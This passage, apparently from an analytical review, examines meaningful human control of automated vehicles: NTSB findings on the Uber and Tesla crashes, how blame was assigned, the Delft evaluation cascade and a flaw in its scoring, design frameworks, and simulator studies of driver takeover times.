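The engineers had added the one-second delay because they feared that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently for no reason. After the delay, the car would brake hard only if this could still prevent the collision. By then it was too late to prevent the collision, and the engineers had not programmed the car to brake hard just to make an impact less severe.

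The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact, not before it as Calvert and colleagues believed. She was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down towards it for 34% of the time that the car was moving on public roads. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and start to respond, which would probably have been enough to avoid the crash or reduce its severity.

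The investigators also described decisions inside the company:

- Uber taught its operators to expect jaywalkers, using motorised dummies on a closed course, but its software could not anticipate them.
- It switched off Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking during tests, to avoid possible radar interference.
- About five months before the crash, it reduced the crew of each car from two people to one.
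- Between April 2017 and February 2018, it found that 18 operators had broken its rule against using phones, yet supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings from the cameras facing the operators.

Uber had no safety division, and its head of operations doubled as safety manager without experience in the field. So although people in the company knew about the jaywalkers and the phones, nobody with the right expertise was responsible for connecting these facts. This is much better evidence of a tracing failure than a disclaimer is.

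The verdict on the operator is less certain. Uber's training course lasted at least three weeks and covered the system's limitations. The operator had completed the test route 73 times in autonomous mode, and the NTSB ruled out lack of knowledge of the system as a factor. She presumably also knew that she was there to prevent crashes. The 2018 wording of the tracing condition requires only understanding, and only from one person, so she may well have satisfied it for the whole system.

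Calvert and colleagues can avoid this conclusion because they sensibly require ability as well as knowledge. According to the NTSB, research consistently finds that people are very poor at monitoring automation for failures, and get worse as failures become rarer. If so, hardly anyone, however well trained, could meet the ability requirement while sitting alone and watching a fairly reliable car. The objection would then apply to the job Uber created as well as to the person who did it badly.

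The central reservation had a decorative brick area that looked like a footpath, although there were signs against crossing there. After the crash, the city replaced the bricks with rocks that are hard to walk on. The wide Delft definition of a system includes the road, so the replacement made the system a little more responsive to the reasons for keeping pedestrians off the road, without any change to the car.

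### What tracking adds to "it malfunctioned"

Calvert and colleagues infer that tracking failed, since there was good reason for each car to brake or swerve and it did not. By the same reasoning, an old car whose brakes have failed does not track its driver's reasons either. That seems correct, but we don't need a theory of control to see it. If tracking only meant braking when there is good reason to, calling a crash a tracking failure would add little to saying that the car malfunctioned.

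In the Florida and Arizona crashes, however, nothing had broken. Tesla's system lacked an ability that its designers had never included. Uber's software reported no sensor or system failure, and it suppressed braking as its engineers had intended. Investigators who look only for malfunctions would find none in these cars, and the person behind the wheel may then seem to be the only one to blame.

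It is more informative to ask which reasons the cars responded to. The Uber car responded to its engineers' wish to avoid needless emergency manoeuvres when the pedestrian's safety should have taken priority. People had chosen that ranking and could change it. Uber later phased out the braking delay and allowed the car to brake hard even when braking would only reduce the force of an impact.

An engineer might say that "bad design" describes this well enough, but tracking also connects a technical choice to the people whose interests it served or neglected, which matters when we ask who should answer for it. The concept was not needed to discover these problems, since the NTSB found all of them without mentioning it.

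A single crash is also poor evidence about tracking, which depends on how a system would behave across a range of situations. For the first two crashes, we have broader evidence. The track tests showed that the Tesla's weakness extended to crossing traffic in general, and Uber's rule of discarding an object's history would have caused trouble whenever the software kept reclassifying the object.

The verdict on the crash into the parked police car has no such support. Calvert and colleagues did not know what the automated car had detected or what its driver had done, and they marked the suggested cause as unconfirmed, so they should probably have left the verdict open.

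They nevertheless extend their conclusion to SAE levels 1 to 3 in general, which is far more than three crashes can support. They are also not quite consistent about tracking, since they later say the systems might "in some sense" have satisfied the condition for the driver. They accept that human drivers might not have prevented these crashes, and that a crash need not indicate a loss of control. These qualifications are reasonable, but make it hard to treat the failure to brake as decisive.

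### Who answered for the crashes

The NTSB does not assign blame, and US law bars the use of its reports as evidence in civil claims for damages. Its statements of probable cause are still easy to read as verdicts. In the Uber case, it named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and listed the company's failings as contributing factors. In *Death By Uber 4*, Green objects to this ranking because the investigators had recognised the loss of vigilance that Green considers inevitable after 72 routine trips.

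Prosecutors also singled out the operator. An Arizona county attorney decided in 2019 that there was no basis for criminal charges against Uber, but prosecutors charged the operator with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation. In the Florida case, the highway patrol cited the lorry driver for failing to give way, a non-criminal traffic violation.

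The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for the nearest human operator when that person is blamed for what an automated system did, even though they may have had little control over it. The operator absorbs blame as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision, but this protects the technology and its makers rather than the people in the car.

The phrase fits the Uber operator only in part. She could do almost nothing in the last second, but responsibility can be traced to an earlier choice, as it is for a drunk driver. She had put her phone in the centre console before the trip began, and company policy forbade her to use it. Tracing gives us good reason to hold her partly responsible, and it also leads back to the managers who removed her colleague and seldom checked the recordings. The managers can be morally responsible without having committed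 a crime, since criminal guilt usually requires more. But she alone faced punishment, which leaves out much of the responsibility that tracing identifies.

A civil jury came closer to dividing responsibility in this way. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami assigned 67% of the fault for a 2019 crash in Key Largo, Florida, to the driver and 33% to Tesla. The driver was using Autopilot and reaching for a dropped phone when the Tesla hit a parked car. The crash killed a woman standing nearby and seriously injured her companion. The jury awarded about $243 million against Tesla, most of it in punitive damages, and the company said it would appeal.

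This outcome fits the idea that a driver and a manufacturer can both be responsible for one crash, and it shows that warning drivers does not always protect a company from liability. But the jury was applying the law on defective products and inadequate warnings, which did not require it to find one person who understood both the system and their own responsibility. Its percentages therefore do not measure how far anyone met the tracing condition.

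The case against the designers is stronger for the later crashes than for the first. In September 2017, the NTSB recommended that Tesla and five other carmakers restrict their level 2 systems to the conditions they had designed them for. In March 2019, another Tesla drove under a lorry crossing its path in Delray Beach, Florida, killing its driver. This time the NTSB listed Tesla's failure to limit where drivers could use the system as a contributing factor. By then, Tesla's designers were surely able to understand both the hazard and their own part in it.

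In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States to add warnings and controls, because the existing ones might not prevent drivers from misusing automatic steering. Tracing is meant to prevent harm as well as identify who is to blame, so a recall can be more useful than damages paid six years later.

### How often control is adequate

Investigators study trips that end in crashes, so their evidence cannot be used to estimate how often control is adequate. Calvert and colleagues cite an estimate of about one accident for every 42,017 miles of automated driving, with the vast majority of accidents occurring at under 10 mph. They say it remains unclear whether automated cars are safer than conventional ones. The NTSB concluded in 2017 that nobody could judge the safety of these systems without reliable figures for how many miles people drive with them. Without those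 figures, a rise in crashes could mean either that a system had become more dangerous or that people were using it more.

Even a low crash rate would not show that operators were in control, because they could have been lucky. Uber's cars had travelled the Tempe route about 50,000 times before the crash. On her previous lap, about 23 minutes before the car hit the pedestrian, the operator looked down for 26.5 seconds straight on the same stretch of road. She was no better placed to take over then than at the time of the crash, 9.58 pm. Nothing happened on that lap, and investigators learned that she had looked away only because they were examining the recording of a fatal trip.

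## Scoring a driving system against the conditions

Crash investigators can show how control failed in one car, but engineers and regulators also need to judge a design before anyone crashes. Researchers at Delft have proposed several tools for this. The evaluation cascade scores how far a driving system meets the tracing condition. The other tools are a list of four design properties, an inventory of a driving system's parts, and a framework for mapping who can control what. All four tools make vague judgements more explicit, but the cascade's score looks more precise than it is.

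### How the evaluation cascade works

Santoni de Sio and colleagues describe the cascade as a table that puts numbers on a subjective assessment, mainly for policymakers and engineers. The assessor considers everyone who might have some control over the system, such as the driver and the designers. Each of them gets a score on a six-point scale, with 5 the highest, for four aspects:

- A: operational control of the vehicle
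- B: human involvement in the system
- C: the ability to understand and use the system
- D: the ability to understand one's own moral responsibility for it

Aspects C and D are the two parts of the tracing condition. A and B cover what must be in place before there is any human control to assess: something must operate the vehicle, and people must be involved.

The calculation has four steps:

1. Take the highest score that anyone received for A. This is the running score.
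2. Take the highest score for B. If it is lower than the running score, it becomes the new running score.
3. Do the same for C.
4. Do the same for D. The running score is now the system's result.

Santoni de Sio and colleagues use the highest score for each aspect because one agent who performs perfectly may be enough to guarantee control in that respect. The running score can only fall, so strength in one aspect can't make up for weakness in another. If the highest scores were 5, 5, 5 and 0, their average would be 3.75, but the cascade gives 0. This seems right for tracing, since people who understand a car perfectly but accept no responsibility for it do not meet the condition.

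The final score is the minimum of four maxima, so the order of the aspects does not affect it, although the running scores show where it drops.

The published example is a dual-mode vehicle.

| Aspect | Running score | Highest score that this implies |
|---|---|---|
| A: operational control | 5 | 5 |
| B: human involvement | 4 | 4 |
| C: understanding and use | 2 | 2 |
| D: moral responsibility | 2 | 2 or more |

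The vehicle therefore scores 2 out of 5. Santoni de Sio and colleagues conclude that it is fairly easy to establish who or what is operating such a car, but much harder to ensure that somebody understands the car and their own responsibility for it.

If the published figures are running scores, the last column follows from the arithmetic, because the score had already fallen to 2 at aspect C and would have stayed there even if somebody had scored 5 for moral responsibility. A designer needs to know whether moral responsibility itself scored low or was only capped by the earlier score, because teaching drivers what the car can do will not help much if nobody accepts responsibility for it. Anyone who uses the cascade should therefore publish both the original and the running scores.

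Aspect A is also puzzling because Santoni de Sio and colleagues say that the highest score comes from the human agents, but they attribute the 5 for operational control to the car's automation. If only people counted, a driverless taxi would score 0 for operational control and so 0 overall, which would contradict the Delft account's central claim that people can have meaningful control over a car that nobody is steering. The automation therefore has to count, but then aspect A is not very informative, since something is always operating a moving car.

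### The source of the table

Researchers cite different publications as the origin of the cascade. Santoni de Sio and colleagues credit it to a 2019 paper, listed in their references as the study of the three crashes. But in that study Calvert and colleagues give only yes-or-no verdicts and use no six-point scale. Simeon Calvert, the Delft traffic engineer who led the study, later credited a "cascade model" to a 2024 publication.

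The more likely source is *A human centric framework for the analysis of automated driving systems* (Calvert, Heikoop and colleagues, 2019). It breaks a driving system into its components, suggests how to put meaningful human control into practice, and gives four examples, of which the dual-mode vehicle is presumably one. The confusion matters because the value of a score depends on the reasons for it, and Santoni de Sio and colleagues do not explain in their later discussion why understanding scored 2 rather than 1 or 3.

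### A high score when nobody meets both parts

A more serious fault in the cascade appears when knowledge and responsibility belong to different people, as in the example of the carmaker whose software misses cyclists at dusk. The scores below are invented for such a case.

| Aspect | Carmaker's engineers | Driver | Automation | Highest | Running score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: operational control | 0 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
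| B: human involvement | 4 | 5 | – | 5 | 5 |
| C: understanding and use | 5 | 1 | – | 5 | 5 |
| D: moral responsibility | 1 | 5 | – | 5 | 5 |

Santoni de Sio and colleagues write that the tracing condition requires at least one agent to have both sufficient expertise and moral awareness, but the scoring rule they describe does not enforce this. It takes the highest score for each aspect separately, even if the two scores belong to different agents. A system can therefore score a perfect 5 when nobody meets both parts of the condition.

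We can correct the fault by taking the lower of C and D for each person before comparing people. This gives 1 for both the engineers and the driver, so the best individual score is 1. Since A and B are both 5, the system's result is also 1.

This corrected score can never be higher than the original one, because the lower of a person's two scores can't exceed the highest score for either aspect. The cascade can therefore overstate, but not understate, how far a system meets the tracing condition. The published 2 out of 5 for the dual-mode vehicle is an upper limit, and the true figure would be lower if the scores for understanding and responsibility came from different people.

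The fault could also reverse the Delft group's own conclusions. In the crash study, Calvert and colleagues concluded that neither the designers nor the drivers met the tracing condition, because the designers had the understanding without the sense of responsibility, and the drivers the opposite. The cascade would combine the designers' understanding with the drivers' sense of responsibility and produce a fairly high score. The crash study's yes-or-no table is cruder, but it avoids this mistake because it has separate columns for drivers and designers.

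The correction allows for the way companies normally divide work between people, though it may look too strict for them. An engineer might know about the problem with cyclists and report it to the safety manager responsible for fixing it. If the engineer reports it properly, the manager will understand it too and should get a higher score for aspect C. If the manager's score remains low, the report has not conveyed that understanding, and the system's low result is justified.

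Aspect C covers both understanding a system and being able to use it, but a person can have one ability without the other. The Uber operator knew the system but was in no state to take over from it. Averaging the two abilities would hide this, so it would be better to score them separately and keep the lower figure. No aspect covers authority, which the 2018 wording of the tracing condition also leaves out, so a junior engineer with no power to delay a release could score 5 on both C and D.

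### Four properties for designers

A larger group at Delft dealt with authority directly. In *Meaningful human control*, Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021) proposed four properties that designers can aim for in any system that combines people and AI. The 13 authors, including van den Hoven and Veluwenkamp, came from engineering, computer science, philosophy, ethnography and design. They brainstormed ways to satisfy the tracking and tracing conditions and grouped the results into themes.

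One of the two examples given by Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues is a useful test of all four properties. It is a car that can complete a whole trip without help, an ability its maker emphasises in advertising. The driver must supervise the car constantly but need not hold the wheel, and the car does not check whether the driver is alert. If it needs help, it shows a message and sounds a loud signal. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues call the car "conditionally automated", which is SAE International's name for level 3, but the need for constant supervision would make it level 2.

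The system should have an explicit moral operational design domain, and the AI should stay inside it. This domain covers where and how a car ought to work, as well as where it can work, which is all an ordinary operational design domain covers. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues compare this to a hammer, which a person can use as a weapon but ought to use on nails. A car might be well within its technical limits on a narrow street outside a school, but its designers and the city could still decide that it should not take a short cut there when children are going home. Kozlovski used this idea to limit which of a passenger's reasons a car should consider.

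People and AI should also have appropriate and compatible representations of each other and of their situation. The car in the example seems to fail this condition badly. Its advertising encourages the driver to think the car can manage alone, but it is designed for an alert driver and never checks that the driver is alert. Each therefore relies on the other to deal with an emergency. An assessor who scores one agent at a time, as the cascade requires, could easily miss this failure because it concerns the relation between driver and car.

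The third property is that a person's responsibility should be in proportion to their ability and authority to control the system. The car's driver has the authority to brake at any time, but may not be able to brake well after half an hour of watching. The junior engineer has plenty of ability but no authority. In both cases, the company should either provide the missing ability or authority or assign the person less responsibility.

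Finally, there should be explicit links between what the AI does and the actions of people who are aware of their moral responsibility. Suppose the car brakes late because of a setting someone chose to reduce false alarms. A designer could satisfy this property by recording who approved the setting and what risks they considered. The person must also have known that they were morally responsible for the decision, so a signature alone would not be enough.

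These properties improve on the cascade by including authority and the fit between person and machine, but they are aims rather than measurements. Brainstorming does not show that the list is complete, and the words "appropriate" and "commensurate" leave most of the difficult judgements to the assessor. Some researchers now use questionnaires to ask drivers about their control. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) compares the answers with how people drive in a simulator.

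### The components behind a score

An assessor needs to know what a driving system consists of before judging whether somebody understands it. Santoni de Sio and colleagues describe a taxonomy that sorts the core components into four categories: vehicle, driver, infrastructure and environment. It is meant to let people follow the chain of control from each component to the person who can affect it.

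When an automated car encounters a cyclist at dusk, for example, the relevant parts of the driving system might include the vehicle's camera and classification software, the driver's attention and knowledge, the street lighting and lane markings, and the weather and surrounding traffic. The engineers may understand the camera, while only the road authority knows that the street lights are about to be dimmed. Asking who understands each component, rather than who "understands the system", would reveal this division.

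The Delft psychologist Daniël Heikoop and colleagues used a related approach to compare what each level of automation demands of drivers with what drivers can do. They divided driving into using practised skills (such as keeping in lane), applying learned rules, and drawing on knowledge in unfamiliar situations. They found the largest mismatch around level 3. This kind of analysis could make scores for aspect C less arbitrary, because the assessor would compare a person's abilities with a list of specific tasks.

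In *Designing automated vehicle and traffic systems towards meaningful human control*, Calvert, Johnsen and George (2024) combined the components with the proximity scale. They gave people, vehicles and infrastructure a row each, ordered from distal to proximal. Vehicle legislation is a distal way of building human reasons into a car, while the goals and limits in its control software are more proximal. For infrastructure, road design is distal and a traffic signal is proximal. They acknowledge that the exact positions are debatable but say they are not critical.

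They also express the designer's task as a formula:

Reasons(car) → Reasons(human) + *b*

The designer should make the reasons built into the car match human reasons as closely as possible, then add a buffer, *b*, for any remaining difference. The buffer might be extra time for a handover, or a request for the driver to confirm an action. Nobody could calculate *b*, because reasons have no common unit, but a designer who is unsure what people want should still leave a margin for error.

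Calvert and colleagues base their case for including infrastructure partly on experience with other vehicles. In 2018, 64 fully automated metros ran in 42 cities on 1,026 km of track, and the researchers knew of no major accident caused primarily by the automation. They attribute this record largely to separate tracks and control centres. By contrast, they report that unmanned aircraft have accidents about 100 times as often as piloted general aircraft, mainly because of badly designed controls and interfaces.

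Neither comparison transfers directly to cars. Cities can't separate most roads from pedestrians as they separate a metro line, and operators may accept more crashes when nobody is on board. But the metros support the 2018 paper's suggestion that changing the road can be as effective as changing the car. An assessor who looked only at the vehicle and its driver would miss this option.

### Calvert's general framework

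Calvert (2025), in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, extended this work to autonomous systems of any kind. He reviewed how people had applied meaningful human control in defence, driving and healthcare, compared it with five related concepts, and consulted six experts about which concepts to include. From this he derived nine principles. Several restate existing theory, including tracking, tracing and the distinction between proximal and distal control. Others are more practical, such as involving a broad range of stakeholders and making clear how people and machines share control.

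Redundancy is the main addition. Calvert observes that the theory omitted it, although backup systems can increase control. If a driver does not respond to an alert, for example, a remote supervisor or a second system might stop the car safely. This correction is important because tracing requires at least one suitable person, but not a substitute for when that person is distracted or ill.

The framework arranges the people and organisations around the technology in three layers. The user and the machine are at the centre, with any remote supervisor at the edge of this layer. The second layer contains designers, user training and the surrounding environment, and the third contains government, regulators and society. Calvert gives a five-part process for diagramming a particular system. The last column of the table applies this process to an invented case in which a carmaker changes its level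 2 software overnight.

| Part of the process | What the analyst does | The overnight update |
|---|---|---|
| Sub-systems | Lists the people, organisations and technology, and classes each as proximal or distal | The driver and car are proximal; the maker and the approval authority are distal |
| Proximal process | Works out who or what can operate the system, and how they improve | The driver can brake, but discovers the changes only by driving |
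| Distal process | Works out who can change the system from outside, and how | The maker can alter the software, and the authority can restrict its use |
| Tracing | Follows the chain of control, checking people's knowledge, ability and backup | Nobody has told the driver what changed, or planned for a driver who doesn't respond |
| Tracking | Finds where human reasons enter the design, and how people can check and correct the results | Engineers decided how much room to give cyclists, who have no way to object |

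Calvert suggests three further steps for adapting the framework to a particular field. The analyst identifies the field's laws and constraints, decides where people must be able to intervene and what happens in an emergency, and then checks the result with regulators, practitioners and others affected by it. His worked example is medical diagnosis, where a physician might have to approve the AI's conclusions before treatment.

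The framework is most useful for its attention to change. Calvert distinguishes deliberate external changes, such as software updates, new laws and driver training, from gradual learning by the user and the machine. A score describes a system at one time, but the car's software or driver may later change. An assessor who used the five-part process would at least know when to repeat the assessment.

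Calvert seems too optimistic in writing that users become increasingly able to exert control as they gain experience. Experience may teach a driver how the car usually behaves, but the NTSB's conclusion about monitoring suggests that a long run of uneventful trips can also reduce control. The diagram should allow for experience to have either effect.

The framework does not produce a score. Calvert says research on qualitative and quantitative evaluation is still under way, and that people should treat the framework as guidance. He finds tracking harder to include than tracing, because somebody still has to define and validate the relevant human reasons for each system.

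### How much weight the scores can bear

Santoni de Sio and colleagues call the assessment subjective and expect policymakers and engineers to make it, so a carmaker could assess its own product. The company's engineers know the most about its software, but they also have the most to gain from a high score. This conflict of interest is especially awkward for aspect D, where assessors must judge whether people like themselves accept enough responsibility.

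We also need to know whether different assessors would agree, which Santoni de Sio and colleagues do not report testing. An easy test would be to have several assessors independently score a car from the same description. They would likely disagree, since even experts describe the driver's task differently. Calvert and Zgonnikov (2025), in *A lack of meaningful human control for automated vehicles*, write that a level 3 driver must remain vigilant and ready to take over at all times, while SAE International requires such a driver only to be receptive to an alert. An assessor who followed Calvert and Zgonnikov would be scoring drivers on a much harder task.

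The lowest aspect score alone determines the final score, so a small disagreement about one aspect can change the result greatly or not at all. In the dual-mode example, changing operational control from 5 to 4 would make no difference, but changing understanding from 2 to 1 would halve the final score. Understanding is also harder to judge than who is steering, so the final score in this example depends on the more uncertain of the two judgments.

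Taking the highest score for each aspect also makes an inflated score more likely when assessors list more people. Suppose ten engineers all deserve a 3 for understanding, and an assessor has a one-in-five chance of mistakenly giving each of them a 4. If the assessor lists only one engineer, the highest score will be too high 20% of the time. If the assessor lists all ten, it will be too high about 89% of the time, assuming the mistakes are independent. A large company could therefore appear to have better control than a small one just because it has more staff to assess. Assessors could reduce the problem by naming the responsible people in advance.

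Even if assessors agreed, their scores might not measure control. To validate the cascade, researchers would have to show that its scores predict something else that matters, such as whether drivers can name a car's limitations or how quickly a company fixes a known hazard. Nobody seems to have done this. Santoni de Sio and colleagues acknowledge that they applied their methods mostly in desk research and simulations, with little feedback from real roads.

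Calvert and Zgonnikov's paper gives some indirect support for the dual-mode vehicle's low score. It reports a workshop where 11 experts from universities, applied research institutes, industry and government generally agreed that drivers' control at levels 2 and 3 is often not meaningful. They thought that many drivers misunderstand what their cars can do, and sometimes don't know which mode the car is in. However, the workshop began with a presentation on meaningful human control, and the experts discussed the issues in groups and did not score any cars. Their agreement makes a low score plausible, but it doesn't show that the score should be 2.

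The experts also wanted certification that continues after a car goes on sale and covers software updates that affect its behaviour. Scores could help with this, but regulators would need a pass mark, and the theory does not provide one. Santoni de Sio and colleagues say that deciding how much control makes somebody a suitable target for moral responsibility is beyond the theory's scope. Suryana, in the Delft doctoral thesis *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles*, offers for debate the proposition that nobody will ever hear the words "This system is fully under meaningful human control". If that is right, regulators cannot simply demand a perfect score and would have to decide whether a lower one, such as 3 out of 5, is enough.

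## Simulator experiments on handovers and shared steering

Researchers can use simulators to measure some of what the evaluation cascade leaves to an assessor's judgement. Santoni de Sio and colleagues take the tracing condition to require practical skill as well as knowledge. For the driver of a level 2 or level 3 car, the most important skill is taking over in time. In a simulator, researchers can make the automation fail repeatedly without endangering anyone, compare ways of dividing the steering between driver and car, and ask drivers how much control they felt they had.

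### What a driver does in a handover

A successful handover from a level 3 car to a driver who is watching a film has five steps, which may overlap:

1. Request: the car sounds an alert, shows a message or vibrates the seat.
2. Attention: the driver notices the alert, looks at the road and works out what is wrong.
3. Grip: the driver puts down the screen and moves their hands to the wheel and their feet to the pedals.
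4. Decision: the driver chooses whether to brake or change lanes, and starts to do it.
5. Stable control: the driver finishes the manoeuvre and settles at a suitable speed and position in the lane.

Most experiments measure takeover time, which runs from the takeover request to the driver's first deliberate steering or braking. If the car makes no request, measurement starts when the hazard appears. Researchers often count an input as deliberate once the driver has turned the wheel two degrees or pressed the brake pedal a tenth of the way down. Takeover time ends at step 4, before we know whether the driver can control the car.

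*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) describes the driver's first conscious input as the start of meaningful human control. This standard is much looser than the tracing condition, because drivers can brake in alarm before they understand the situation. In the simulator used for *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving* (2026), braking immediately switched off the automation and gave the driver control of the steering too, so a startled driver might have to steer past roadworks before deciding where to go.

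### How long drivers take

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined the results of 129 experiments with 4,556 participants, nearly all in simulators. The average takeover time was 2.72 seconds, but averages for different groups and conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The slowest group had a 60-second countdown, so its members may have been able to react sooner. Drivers with time to spare may check their mirrors or adjust their seat first. A very quick response may just mean that the situation was dangerous.

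Comparisons within the same experiment are more informative than the overall average.

| Condition | Compared with | Difference in average takeover time |
|---|---|---|
| Long warning | Short warning | 1.35 s slower |
| Holding a device | No handheld device | 1.33 s slower |
| Eyes closed | Alert, with no other task | 1.19 s slower |
| Other traffic | No traffic | 0.49 s slower |
| Hands-free visual task | No other task | 0.29 s slower |
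| Request to take over | No request | 0.58 s faster |
| Second takeover | First takeover | 1.00 s faster |
| Alert with sound | Visual alert only | 1.41 s faster |

The figures for closed eyes, traffic and sound each come from five or fewer experiments, but the effect of handheld devices is better supported. Zhang and colleagues found no clear effect of tasks that occupy only a driver's memory or hearing, and no consistent effect of age. They recommend that drivers not be allowed to use handheld devices if they might have to take over urgently.

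Practice makes these averages harder to apply to real roads. In 92 of the 129 experiments, the same people took part in more than one condition, so many of the recorded takeovers were not the driver's first. When a car has driven itself without trouble for months, its owner's next takeover is much more like a first one. The averages also leave out people who never responded.

Takeover times are skewed, with a minority of drivers taking much longer than the rest. Conditions that raise the average also tend to widen the spread (correlation 0.82). Zhang and colleagues point out that crashes depend on the extreme cases, such as a driver who has fallen asleep, and decline to infer a safe warning time from their data.

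The few figures from real roads are lower. Liang and colleagues calculate an average of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers that four manufacturers reported. Most of these drivers were probably trained testers watching the road, so their speed is a poor guide to how quickly an owner watching a film would take over.

*Systematic review and meta analysis of take over time from automated driving*, a later analysis of 51 studies, associates takeover requests with 64.7% shorter takeover times, a much larger benefit than the earlier review found. It also associates heavier traffic with faster takeovers, whereas Zhang and colleagues found slower ones, possibly because traffic gives drivers more to check but also makes some situations more urgent. Both reviews found that requests help, which leaves level 2 drivers at a disadvantage when the automation fails silently, because they get no warning and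 have to notice the error themselves.

### How much warning is enough

Warning time is the interval between the request and the moment when the car reaches the limit of what it can handle. Liang and colleagues, who reviewed 100 articles, propose calculating it as follows:

Warning time = predicted takeover time + buffer

The buffer gives the driver time to complete the manoeuvre and allows for errors in the prediction. Many experimenters have used a seven-second warning. In one such experiment, young drivers talking on the phone in dense traffic took 3.66 seconds on average to take over, with a standard deviation of 1.24 seconds. This left the average driver a buffer of 3.34 seconds to avoid the obstacle, and a driver one standard deviation slower only 2.1 seconds. In another experiment, drivers needed a buffer of at least four seconds to keep collisions below a preset rate. The comparison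 is rough because the experiments differed in other ways, but it suggests that seven seconds can be too short even for an average driver.

The studies that Liang and colleagues summarise recommend warning times of 5 to 15 seconds. These recommendations depend partly on which times each study tested. Nine of the studies tested more than one warning time, and six of those recommended the longest they tested.

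A warning can also come too early, because drivers who see nothing wrong may take it for a false alarm and ignore it. Liang and colleagues therefore expect takeovers to improve and then get worse as warnings come earlier, although they describe this relationship only in general terms. They favour warnings that adapt to the driver and the traffic, which would require the car to predict how long a particular driver will need to take over.

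Adaptive warnings would also change what we can fairly expect of manufacturers. The tracing condition concerns a particular person's understanding and ability, and a fixed warning based on an average will be too short for some people. Suppose a car's camera shows that the driver is holding a tablet, but the car still gives the same seven seconds of warning it would give an attentive driver. The manufacturer could hardly claim that the driver had a fair chance, even if the warning met the legal minimum.

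### Distraction and the quality of control

Takeover time doesn't measure how well somebody drives afterwards. Two Delft experiments addressed this by having people take over in different traffic and with different distractions. *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025) combined driving measurements with questionnaires about the experience, over nine takeovers with a seven-second warning. *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025) used a similar design to study warnings of varying length. In both, the distraction was a memory task in which people compare each new item with one from a few steps earlier.

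The requests in these experiments came only 30 to 60 seconds after the automated drive began, and the experimenters had told participants to respond immediately. This is a sensible way to measure what prepared people can do, but it doesn't show what they would do after an hour of automated driving or whether they would think the request worth obeying.

In *When Context Dominates*, Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues (2026) compared the effects of distraction with those of the hazard. The 38 drivers, whose average age was about 28, each faced six takeovers. The hazard was either a pedestrian who walked into the road and stopped, or a stationary vehicle blocking the left lane. Before each takeover request, the drivers had no other task, held a conversation or did a memory task.

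The type of hazard affected how drivers handled the car more than distraction did. Their manoeuvres were longer and more variable with the pedestrian than with the stationary vehicle. Both distractions left people's hands and eyes free, so the result fits the earlier review but does not show that reading or holding a phone is harmless.

A longer manoeuvre is not necessarily worse. Azimi and colleagues measured from the driver's first input until the car had stopped or passed the hazard, and a careful driver may well take longer around a person than around a wreck. They also recorded the car's movements only once per second, which is too coarse to detect small differences in timing. Still, the result is a reason to be cautious about certifying drivers as "ready" by monitoring their eyes or heart rate, because the same driver may be ready for a stationary obstacle but not for a pedestrian.

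### The skills that level 3 assumes

Experiments measure single takeovers, but a driver may need almost any driving skill after a takeover request. In *Human behaviour with automated driving systems*, Heikoop, Hagenzieker and colleagues (2019) estimated how many skills, rules and ways of dealing with unfamiliar situations a driver still needs at each SAE level while the automation is on. They took 128 skills from European driving test standards, 254 rules from the 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, and 65 ways of dealing with unfamiliar situations, such as recognising and handling a skid, from advanced driving courses.

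| Level | Skills | Rules | Ways of dealing with unfamiliar situations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 128 | 254 | 65 |
| 1 | 114–127 | 250–255 | 65–81 |
| 2 | 114 | 250 | 81 |
| 3 | 43–114 | 66–250 | 34–81 |

Drivers need more skills for unfamiliar situations at levels 1 and 2 because they have to learn to supervise and cooperate with the automation. The ranges at level 3 are wide because the number of skills depends on the operational design domain. A system that works only in traffic jams might relieve the driver of no more skills than a level 2 system does. One that works almost everywhere might leave the driver with 43 skills, mostly preparations such as checking the tyres.

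The mismatch arises because the level 3 driver is still the fallback. When the car issues a takeover request, the driver may need any of the 128 skills, including up to 85 that they have not been using. Heikoop and colleagues doubt that a long-term user of such a system could do this. They conclude that level 3 fails the tracking condition because it requires more of drivers than they can intend, let alone perform. For tracing, they suggest that it would be better to hold designers or control-room operators responsible than the driver.

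The second conclusion is more convincing than the first. A driver's lack of practice is direct evidence that the driver may be the wrong person to rely on, but the car could still respond well to other people's reasons. The task counts are also crude, because they give checking the oil the same weight as emergency braking. Heikoop and colleagues did not test their framework on drivers, and they counted the tasks a car takes over rather than the skills people lose. Somebody who uses automation only in motorway jams still practises everything else on other trips.

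Training might reduce the mismatch, but a focus group of 11 Dutch driving examiners was doubtful. Santoni de Sio and colleagues report that the examiners thought nobody is or feels responsible for making sure drivers understand their assistance systems. The examiners did not want monitoring to be one of a driver's main tasks, or part of driver training, because monitoring would take extensive training and a temperament that not everybody has. Their doubt is compatible with the finding that people respond a second faster at their second takeover, because practice can improve a person's response to an alert without making them better at watching for a failure that almost never happens.

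### Two ways of sharing the steering

If people are slow to return to a task, one remedy is to keep them partly involved in it throughout. In haptic shared control, the driver and the automation both apply force to the steering wheel, so the driver can feel where the automation is steering and correct it continuously. In traded control, only one of them steers at a time, and control switches when the driver intervenes.

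Ashwin George, Lucas Suryana and their colleagues at Delft compared handovers with shared steering in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*. Their 24 participants were students and researchers aged 23 to 36. Each wore a virtual-reality headset and drove once without automation, then four times in each automated mode, in random order. Each trial lasted about 103 seconds on a two-way rural road. The car held a constant 50 km/h, and participants could not use the pedals. They had to move into the oncoming lane to overtake slower vehicles, including motorcycles.

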